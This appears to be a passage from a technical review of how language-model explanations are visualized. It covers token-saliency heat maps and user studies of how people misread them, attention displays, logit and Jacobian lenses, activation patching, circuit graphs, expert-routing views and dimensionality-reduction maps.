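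McColeman and colleagues also cite experiments in which people judged averages at least as well from colour as from position. Colour may therefore work well for questions such as which paragraph mattered most, but badly for comparing two particular words. A ranking is an average over many people, and *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) argues for studying how individuals differ before drawing conclusions from one.

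### Word length and other distractions

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with every word shaded on a scale from white to red. The participants believed that the colours showed which words had influenced a model judging whether a review was positive. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

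The scores were random, and each participant saw different ones. With a real model, long words might score higher because they carry more meaning, so a high rating for a long word could be a correct reading of its colour. Random scores don't depend on word length, so if people rate long words higher than short words of the same colour, the difference comes from the reader. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each rating from the colour and nine other properties of the word, the sentence and the display. The model also allowed for participants who gave high ratings to everything.

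Colour had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly understand the display. But several properties that should have been irrelevant also shifted the ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from the larger coloured patch behind a longer word. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that people spot a difference in area more reliably than any other at a glance.
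- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, apparently because participants mixed up what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the others in the sentence, as well as on the colour itself.
- Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

The participants' comments support some of these explanations. One was unsure why a full stop would matter and rated it 3, although the display marked it red. Another counted four shades in a sentence and rated a word 3 because it had the third darkest shade. Some treated very pale words as uncoloured, so readers may miss a small effect that a designer shows with a very pale shade.

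Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people, who read longer sentences and thought the model was checking facts. Their third experiment, in English, had 60 new participants and used real scores from integrated gradients. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used sentences from Wikipedia and showed 64 people random scores and 36 others scores from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on ratings of heat maps in four of these five experiments.

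| Property | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the colour in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
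| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |

Word length is the only factor with an effect in every column, and Jacovi and colleagues found it again with the SHAP scores. Whether the other effects appear depends on the language, the supposed task and the scores, so a designer can't count on them in a new setting. The two teams also share members, so a replication by unrelated researchers would be more convincing.

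The third experiment by Schuff and colleagues also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences as an ordinary heat map, 50 with bars of equal width in a separate area, and 50 with corrected colours. For the correction, a program predicted from the first experiment's results which words people would overrate or underrate, and made their colours paler or stronger to compensate.

The bars removed the word-length effect almost completely, as expected if the effect comes from the size of the coloured patch, but most of the other distortions remained. The effect of rank persisted, although Schuff and colleagues had expected each bar's fixed top and bottom to stop people from judging words relative to their neighbours. The colour correction removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Bars are therefore a good choice for comparing two words of very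 different lengths, but they don't stop readers from substituting their own idea of what should matter.

### Words that belong together

The two words in "New York" share one meaning, but a heat map colours each word separately. Jacovi and colleagues studied whether the colour of "New" changes how important people think "York" is. They compared adjacent words that form a common phrase with adjacent words that don't.

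With random scores, the colour of the first word in a two-word phrase affected how important the second seemed, if the second had a moderate colour. A strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important than its own colour indicated. When neighbouring words were unrelated, a word instead seemed less important beside a strongly coloured one. Jacovi and colleagues call these effects assimilation and contrast, terms from psychology, and suggest that people take in a familiar phrase as a whole but judge unrelated words separately.

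Both effects also appeared with the SHAP scores, but the details changed. The right-hand word in a phrase now influenced its partner, in a direction that depended on the partner's score. A pattern that shifts like this would be hard to correct for. Jacovi and colleagues present their study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, and question whether designers should keep showing scores word by word.

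Some recent tools avoid the problem by scoring larger units. In *CafGa* (2025), an interactive tool for explaining language models, users group the words before the program calculates the scores. Ten people made explanations this way in the first stage of a study. In the second stage, participants rated the human-made explanations the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences instead of single tokens, which it calls noisy. It links sentences in a model's reply to the sentences in the prompt that influenced them most. Giving "New York" or a sentence a single colour prevents its parts from interfering with each other, but it also hides a decisive "not" inside a longer phrase.

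### Displays that people find helpful

People may not want to use a display even if they read it accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort research articles by type, such as randomized trials and systematic reviews. Each expert sorted 200 articles on Epistemonikos, a website that physicians use to find medical evidence. A transformer called XLNet suggested a type for each article and gave its probability. Three versions of the program also highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights in the last layer, averaged over all the heads. These versions showed the weights as background colour, darker or lighter text, or a bar under each word. A fourth version had no highlighting.

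After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's probability were, from 1 to 5. Bars averaged between 1.57 and 1.75, depending on the type of article. Background colour scored higher, at 2.58 for systematic reviews and 2.32 for broad syntheses, which summarize several reviews. The probability scored above 4 for every type of article, regardless of the display.

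Bars also scored poorly on a standard workload questionnaire, with the highest average frustration (49.4). Background colour had the lowest mental demand (37.2, against 48.5 for bars). But the experts rated their performance highest, and their frustration lowest, when they saw no highlighting. Carvallo and colleagues suspect this was because the experts already knew the website without it.

These results are compatible with those of Schuff and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Schuff and colleagues tested whether irrelevant properties changed how people read the scores, while Carvallo and colleagues asked for opinions about usefulness. A reader can get a more accurate impression from bars and still find them annoying. The texts also differed in length. Schuff and colleagues used English sentences of up to about 11 tokens, where a row of bars is easy to read, but a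 whole abstract with a bar under every word looks cluttered. Someone scanning an abstract for a phrase such as "randomly assigned" needs roughly what Wu means by a glance.

The ratings for all three kinds of highlighting may also have been low because attention weights are weak explanations, however they are coloured or drawn. XLNet was also right on about 97% of test articles, so experts may have had little reason to look beyond its suggestion and the probability.

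Five people are too few to establish which display physicians prefer. The study produced 1,000 sets of ratings, but collecting 200 from each person mostly measures that person's taste more precisely. If none of the five had a preference between colour and bars, all five would favour the same one by chance one time in 16, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance when each person counts once. The study gives a reason to test bars on long texts before adopting them, and Carvallo and colleagues list the small sample among its limits.

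Other evidence on preferences is also mixed. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Explainability* describes an eye-tracking experiment with redesigned explanations from LIME, SHAP and two other methods. Participants did not necessarily prefer the simple explanations, and their preferences varied with gender and experience with AI. They found some explanations useful only in certain situations.

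Decisions are a better measure than preferences when a visualization is meant to help people decide something. Mucha, Robert and colleagues (2021), in *Interfaces for Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, ran an online study in which people made estimates using LIME explanations drawn in different ways. They found significant differences between the versions and concluded that exactly how an explanation is drawn matters. Wu cites the study as evidence that people prefer some drawings of the same scores to others, but Mucha and colleagues designed it to measure effects on decisions. The study was a proof of concept for the method and doesn't show which design is best in general.

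### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tests with 32 trained undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular data, such as a person's age and job, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

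In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new cases. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Participants who just worked out the correct answer would therefore score only 50% in the forward test.

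With tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71%. With movie reviews, it raised accuracy by 0.99 points from about 63%, but the 95% interval is wide, from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so this result is indistinguishable from no effect. None of the four other kinds of explanation, including one that combined several methods, clearly helped with text either. In the forward test, seeing the examples a second time may also have raised accuracy, so the design, if anything, favours the explanations.

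The participants saw LIME's five chosen words with their numerical weights, so misread colours can't explain the poor result. One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows a likelier reason. A review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model judged it positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant", and "human" with "devoid", and the model's prediction changed to negative. LIME had given all five of its words weights below 0.04, so nothing suggested that these changes would matter. It also had no score for "devoid", because that word was not in the original.

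LIME worked better on a mostly negative film review that included the phrase "a funny moment or two". It gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one. The edited version kept the positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", and the prediction stayed positive. Five of six participants predicted this correctly after seeing explanations from LIME or from a method that shows a similar training example, up from three of six before. Token scores can help readers predict the model's output when an edit keeps the important words or swaps them for close equivalents. They give little information about words that weren't in the original sentence.

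The participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For movie reviews, they gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.78 out of 7, even though it had hardly helped them predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the output correctly afterwards. This is a good reason not to treat the ratings collected by Carvallo and colleagues, or the 64% in *CafGa*, as evidence of understanding.

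Hase and Bansal's text model was a BiLSTM. Readers of a chatbot's answer have a different task, often checking whether the answer is right. *HoT* (2025) tests a form of highlighting made for this purpose. The language model marks the facts in a question and the places where its written reasoning uses them, so the colours show what the model marked rather than calculated token scores. People then judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions were correct.

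The highlights helped people judge answers faster, and more accurately when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people with highlights judged its answer correctly only about 55% of the time, less often than without them. A highlighted number in a calculation shows where the number came from, but the reader still has to check whether the model should have added or subtracted it. *HoT* points out that language models are right more often than they are wrong. Highlights are therefore useful for getting through many answers quickly, but risky for someone whose job is to catch errors.

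## Showing what happens inside the model on one prompt

Token scores link words in the prompt to the answer without showing the computation in between. To see how a model got from "Colosseum" to "Rome", a viewer needs a display of the layers. Several displays do this, but they show different values, and only some come with an experiment that tests how changing a value affects the output.

### Attention displays

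Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, introduced a tool called BertViz that shows attention weights at three levels of detail:

- The head view prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it draws on. The colour of a line identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight.
- The model view shrinks every head's pattern to a thumbnail and arranges the thumbnails in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head.
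- The neuron view takes one head and one selected token and draws the numbers behind the weights: the query, the keys, their products entry by entry, the sums, and the weights after the softmax.

A researcher can look for an interesting pattern among the thumbnails of attention heads, enlarge that head to read the words, and check how the pattern arises. In one GPT-2 head, for example, attention decreased steadily with distance. The neuron view showed nearly identical queries for every token but the first, so the weights hardly depended on the text's content. A few entries of the vectors produced most of the decrease.

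Vig also gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". One attention head linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", which Vig takes as a sign that the model may encode gender bias. The lines show where this head drew information from, but not whether it affected the rest of the sentence. Someone could test that by altering the head and running the model again.

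BertViz leaves out the value vectors, which Vig planned to add. A head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's attention weight, so a thick line, which shows a large weight, can stand for a small contribution. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 to "nurse", whose value vector has length 2. The comma contributes a vector of length 0.07 and "nurse" one of length 0.6, but the thicker line leads to the comma. Vig suspects that heavy attention to the first token of a text often means that the text contains nothing relevant to the head.

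Attention displays also omit the feed-forward parts of the model. In their survey *Interpretation Meets Safety*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) note that monitoring every head of a large model can be overwhelming, so researchers often average the attention weights or take the maximum.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns the final vector into probabilities, and applies it to the vector after an earlier layer. If h is the activation at some layer and position, then

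lens(h) = softmax(D · norm(h))

where norm is the model's final rescaling and D its decoding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had to stop at that layer. The method needs no training, because every part of the formula already belongs to the model.

The usual display is a grid of layers by positions. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for teaching, each row is a token of the prompt and each column is a layer. Each cell shows the most probable token, with darker shading for a higher probability, and clicking the cell opens a ranked list.

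The open model Llama 3.1 70B splits the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" into ten tokens, four of them for "Colosseum". The model has 80 layers, so the grid, with one row per token and one column per layer, has 800 cells. The last cell of the last row holds the model's actual prediction, "Rome". In the cells to its left, early layers often give tokens that look unrelated, and later layers converge on the answer.

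The other rows contain more than guesses about the next word. At "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", the top ten tokens in layer 40 include "Rome" but not the model's final prediction for the next token. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at "Tower". Both vectors seem to contain facts about the landmark before the words that call for its city.

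### Why a token in the grid may play no part in the answer

The formula gives a top token for any vector, even one that holds nothing a person would recognize as a word. It also assumes that intermediate layers encode information the same way the last layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that this assumption often fails: the lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and doesn't work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

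Even a correct reading shows only that the information is present. A student in a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Later layers may have rejected a stereotyped answer, but the grid would look the same if they had never used "steward" for anything. A model can also rely on information that never reaches the top of any cell's list, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the information went unused.

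In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the correct digit appeared inside a model but did not change its output. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reverse the number 13843234, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. Their tool can decode both what each part of a layer adds and the running total of those additions. At the first wrong digit, the feed-forward part of a layer near the top decoded to "8", but the running total still decoded to "3", and the model wrote 3.

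The same tool draws a flow diagram whose band widths show how much each part contributed. The feed-forward part with the "8" contributed 1.7% of the flow, while others in its layer contributed at least 1.8%. Such a small gap explains very little, though Brunello and colleagues do describe the contribution as slightly below average. The widths come from vector lengths, and a short vector can still change an answer.

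In a more informative test, they inserted the vector for "8" before the wrong digit. The model then wrote 432348313, which gets all eight digits right but adds a 3 at the end. So an "8" at that point could change the output, though it also disturbed the tokens that followed.

### Activation patching

Brunello and colleagues inserted a vector they had chosen themselves. Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same model, so the new activation is one that the model really produces. Lincroft and colleagues show it with the two landmarks:

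1. The model runs on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and predicts "Paris". The program saves the activations.
2. The model runs on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and predicts "Rome".
3. The model runs on the target prompt again, but at layer 20 the program replaces the activation at "um" with the saved one from "Tower". The later layers compute as usual, and the model now predicts "Paris".

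In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. A third grid then shows the patched run and marks the cells that changed.

Researchers usually want a number as well as a changed word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a common measure:

recovery = (M_patched − M_target) / (M_source − M_target)

M can be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If M is 4 in the source run, −4 in the target run and 2 in the patched run, recovery is 6/8, or 75%. Recovery can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and it becomes unstable when the two unpatched runs give similar values of M.

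The experiment supports only the claim that, in this model and this pair of prompts, the activation from "Tower" at layer 20 is enough to turn "Rome" into "Paris". It doesn't show that the model stores the location only there, or that layer 20 would matter for Big Ben. To support a broader claim, researchers repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts, and usually plot the effect at each layer as a line.

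The patch also replaces the entire vector, which in this model has 8,192 numbers. The cell listed "France" and "Paris", but the vector may also have carried information that the lens can't read, and the patch moved all of it. Lincroft and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the user learns that the output depended on the tokens shown in the cell.

A patch that doesn't change the output is just as hard to interpret. The information may have been elsewhere, or an earlier layer may already have copied it to a position the patch did not cover.

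### A lens for earlier layers

A lens can read earlier layers better if it corrects for the way the encoding changes from layer to layer. The tuned lens does this by training a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which calculates the correction from the model's own slopes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define a matrix for each layer ℓ:

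J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The derivative measures how much a small change in the activation at layer ℓ would change the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers positions and a thousand prompts. To read an activation h, the program computes softmax(D · norm(J_ℓ h)). If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging removes much of what is specific to one prompt. The resulting words are ones the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, by contrast, tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss intermediate steps.

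In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, it showed "edly", the next piece of the word. The model's text contained none of the arithmetic.

The method also allows more selective patching. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is better evidence about a particular word than replacing the whole vector would give. But because they swapped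 the directions at every token position, the result doesn't show where in the prompt the word mattered.

Even a word that passes such a test may matter only for some tasks. *J-Space*, Hugging Face's explanation of the method, describes an experiment on a Spanish passage. After the intervention, Claude answered a question with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but still continued the passage in good Spanish. Claude apparently used the passage's language in two ways, and the intervention disrupted only one.

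The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The directions it finds account for no more than 10% of each activation's variance.

The Jacobian lens may also work worse on small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller of two GPT-2 models and at 22 of 23 in the larger. Gurnee and colleagues studied much bigger models and found that at least one of their effects tended to grow with model size, so both results may be right. The logit lens is still a sensible first choice for a small model.

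### Circuit graphs

A circuit graph is meant to show the whole chain of steps from prompt to answer, whereas a lens describes one activation at a time and a patch tests one replacement. Anthropic researchers introduced the current method, called the attribution graph, in March 2025. Walker and Ewetz later used the same name for their graphs of text.

Individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward parts, make poor building blocks for such a graph because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore build a replacement model whose units are easier to label. The procedure has six steps:

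1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the feed-forward parts using features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
2. For the chosen prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference wherever the features fail to match the original. They keep the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at the values from the original run.
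3. They draw a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely output. The link from node s to node t has the strength a_s × w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st the weight between them.
4. They prune the graph, removing nodes and links with little influence on the output.
5. They label the remaining features, mostly by hand, and group those that play the same role.
6. They test the result by changing the features in the original model.

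Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and connects with a weight of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The link then has a strength of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If a feature for capitals adds 0.6, the "Austin" feature receives 1.8 in total. The contributions can be added like this only because step 2 holds the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed.

Pruning makes the graph readable but removes part of the explanation. It uses the same sum over paths that Walker and Ewetz use for text. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, other than error terms.

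| Pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 236 | 0.87 |
| Light | 137 | 0.83 |
| Default | 55 | 0.70 |
| Heavy | 27 | 0.58 |

Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links after pruning. Published diagrams have perhaps ten labelled boxes because researchers group the nodes in step 5. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed, so the diagrams reflect the researchers' judgment as well as the model's computation.

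### From Dallas to Austin

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it might have learned a direct association between the two cities.

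The graph showed two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". One went through a group of Texas features, which led to "Austin" together with features for capitals. The other was more direct.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups' labels before measuring any effects, then tested the groups in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

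In the most direct test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the state matters as an intermediate step on this prompt, but it doesn't show how much of the answer normally comes from the direct route.

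### What circuit graphs leave unexplained

The Dallas case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the published findings cover a small fraction of what the model does. Barez and colleagues list this kind of selective reporting among the field's general problems. Lindsey and colleagues do acknowledge the selection, describing their cases as a biased sample that proves only that certain mechanisms exist.

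The error terms make the outputs match on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded those on which the original model was most confident. Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced back through the graph stops when it reaches one. When a request for malicious code was written with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

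Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to the "B" in the question, but it didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. That step depended on where the attention heads drew their information from, and the attention weights are fixed in the graph. A BertViz display would show those weights, but not the reason for them.

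The interventions are necessary for these reasons, but they are coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, and Ameisen and colleagues typically reported the layer at which the change had the largest effect. In broader tests on pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

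The labels can also be wrong. Researchers name a feature by reading texts that activate it, which are the same texts shown in general catalogues of features. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They noticed only because they could check the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100, an exhaustive check that isn't possible for a feature labelled "refusal".

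Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each intervention with changes to randomly chosen groups of components of the same size, which would show whether the labelled group has more effect than a random one. They also propose testing whether people predict the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it, much as Hase and Bansal did for token scores. Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how people read explanations comes from other kinds of display. A neat diagram of ten boxes may well persuade people as much as LIME did, whether or not it helps them predict the model's behaviour.

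### Open tools and automatic labels

The first circuit graphs covered Anthropic's own models, which outsiders couldn't inspect. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for open models, along with an interactive display on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. The library computes a graph, displays it for annotation, and lets users set features to new values to check the result. It needs a replacement network already trained for the model. Neuronpedia also hosts Jacobian lenses, and the collection *jacobian lens* offers ready-made ones to download.

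*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images as well as text. Human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

*ADAG* (2026) replaces that manual step. It traces influence through the model's ordinary neurons, which avoids training a replacement network. It then describes each neuron by its links to the prompt and the output, groups neurons with similar profiles, and labels each group in plain language. Neurons did clearly worse than features in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, but *ADAG* calculates influence differently, using a method that an earlier comparison had found to work best.

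Automatic grouping saves a lot of work and lets researchers apply the same rules to every prompt. The labels can still be wrong, and a fluent description may discourage people from checking the neurons behind it.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

None of these displays shows the routing step that some large models add. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This gives the model more capacity without using all of it at once. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

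*MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows these choices for OLMoE and two other open models, JetMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. Users can step through the layers and see which experts the router picked for a token and how much weight each one received. Another view shows all the prompt's tokens side by side, so users can see whether they went to the same experts. The browser replays recorded runs, so viewing them doesn't require powerful hardware, but users can't simply type in a new prompt.

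The tool also goes beyond single prompts by comparing six subject areas, such as law and computer code. For each area, it shows the experts in one layer as a grid, with darker cells for experts used more often. Clicking a bar in a related chart lists up to 40 of the tokens it summarizes, so users can check an average against actual cases.

In the last layer of each model, Raman and colleagues compared the experts used most for biomedical prompts with those used most for legal prompts. The table also shows how many would differ, on average, if each area's experts were chosen at random.

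| Model | Experts per layer | Experts compared | Number that differed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| JetMoE | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6 | 2 | 5.4 |

In all three models, the two subjects shared more experts than random draws would. To tell whether a difference of six out of eight experts reflects specialization, we would need to know how much two batches of legal prompts differ from each other. Raman and colleagues used only five prompts per subject and say that the pattern is not yet statistically established.

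A routing display has much the same limits as a drawing of attention. It shows which experts the model used and how heavily it weighted them, but not what they computed. To find out whether an expert mattered for an answer, someone would have to switch it off and rerun the prompt.

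## Showing what a model has learned in general

A visualization of one prompt only supports claims about that prompt. To describe how a model works internally across many inputs, researchers run it on a large collection of text and summarize the results, usually as a map or a catalogue. A map plots thousands of activations as dots so that readers can see groups. A catalogue has a page for each neuron or feature, with a label and the texts that activate it.

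### Maps of activations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 separates the senses of the word "bank". They run the model on 5,000 sentences containing the word and save the vector at "bank" after one of the middle layers. Each vector has 768 dimensions, which must be reduced to two to plot the 5,000 points on a page. Wu covers three methods for doing this, each of which loses different information.

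Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average vector m from every point and finds the direction u₁ along which the points vary most. It then finds u₂, the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to u₁. A point x gets the coordinates

(u₁·(x − m), u₂·(x − m))

A PCA plot is like a photograph of a cloud of points, taken from the angle that shows the most spread. Two points can look closer than they are, but never farther apart. Wu lists PCA as preserving global distances, but this holds only if the two plotted directions capture most of the variation. If they capture only 20%, clusters that overlap on the page may be far apart in a third direction, so a PCA plot should show the share of variation that each axis captures.

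t-SNE tries to keep each point's neighbours together and lets other distances change. It has three steps:

1. For each pair of points, it computes the probability that point i would choose point j as a neighbour: p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²), where the sum runs over all points k other than i. It combines p(j|i) and p(i|j) into one value P_ij and scales these values so that they add up to 1.
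2. It places the dots on the page and computes a similar probability from their positions y: Q_ij is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²).
3. It moves the dots to minimize KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij), a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

The measure in step 3 penalizes separating close neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If P is 0.10 for two close neighbours and the map puts them so far apart that Q is 0.01, the pair adds 0.10 × ln 10 = 0.23 to the total. If P is 0.01 for two distant points and the map puts them so close together that Q is 0.10, the pair adds −0.02. This second mistake raises the total only indirectly, by leaving less probability for other pairs. The method therefore preserves close neighbours better than the overall layout.

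Cluster size means nothing in a t-SNE plot because the program sets σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. If the points in one cluster are 1 unit apart with σ at 1, and those in another are 10 units apart with σ at 10, the exponential in step 1 is 0.61 for both. The program then draws the two clusters at the same size. The plot therefore wouldn't show that a model represents river banks almost identically everywhere but financial banks in many different ways.

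Distances between clusters can also be misleading. The exponential is about 10⁻²² for two points 10σ apart and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for two points 20σ apart. Both are effectively zero, so P contains almost no information about which of two distant clusters is farther away. If a plot puts "blood bank" midway between river banks and savings banks, that is not evidence that it lies midway between them in the model's representations.

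UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones, and arranges the graph on the page. Its inventors, whom Wu quotes, describe it as faster than t-SNE and "arguably" better at preserving global structure. Like t-SNE, it adjusts its scale to the local density of the points, so the warning about cluster size applies here too.

| Method | What it mainly preserves | What a viewer should not conclude |
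|---|---|---|
| PCA | Large-scale layout, along the two directions of greatest variation | That overlapping groups are the same |
| t-SNE | Each point's nearest neighbours | That a larger cluster is more varied, or that nearby clusters are related |
| UMAP | Nearest neighbours, with some of the overall layout | That cluster sizes or exact distances match the original |

Wu recommends showing several maps side by side and linking them, so that selecting points in one highlights them in the others. A researcher who sees a cluster can also measure distances between its members in the original 768 dimensions, which avoids the distortion caused by reducing those dimensions to draw the map.

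Sometimes a researcher already has a concept in mind and can define an axis for it. Lee and colleagues describe a simple way to find the axis's direction by taking the difference between the average activations for examples with the concept and for examples without it. Researchers have used this method to find directions for hallucinations and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A dot's position along such an axis has a stated meaning, unlike its position in a t-SNE plot. But with hundreds of dimensions and few examples, the two groups will separate along the axis even if the labels are random. The plot should therefore show examples that were not used to compute the direction.

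### A map of attention

BertViz draws one sentence at a time, so a researcher who wants to know what an attention head usually does has to look at many drawings. AttentionViz, which Yeh, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the queries and keys from many sentences on one map. Each token appears as two dots in different colours, one for its query and one for its key. A grid of small maps shows all the heads, and the user can enlarge any map.

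For the map to make sense, a query should lie near the keys it attends to. Distance and attention are related by

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k

so a large product q·k, which produces a large attention weight, goes with a short distance if all the keys have similar lengths. In practice, queries and keys often form two separate clouds. AttentionViz moves the clouds together using two changes that leave attention as it was. Adding the same vector to every key raises all of a query's scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels out. Multiplying the queries by a number and dividing the keys by it leaves every product unchanged. The tool then reduces the vectors to two or three dimensions with one of the methods above.

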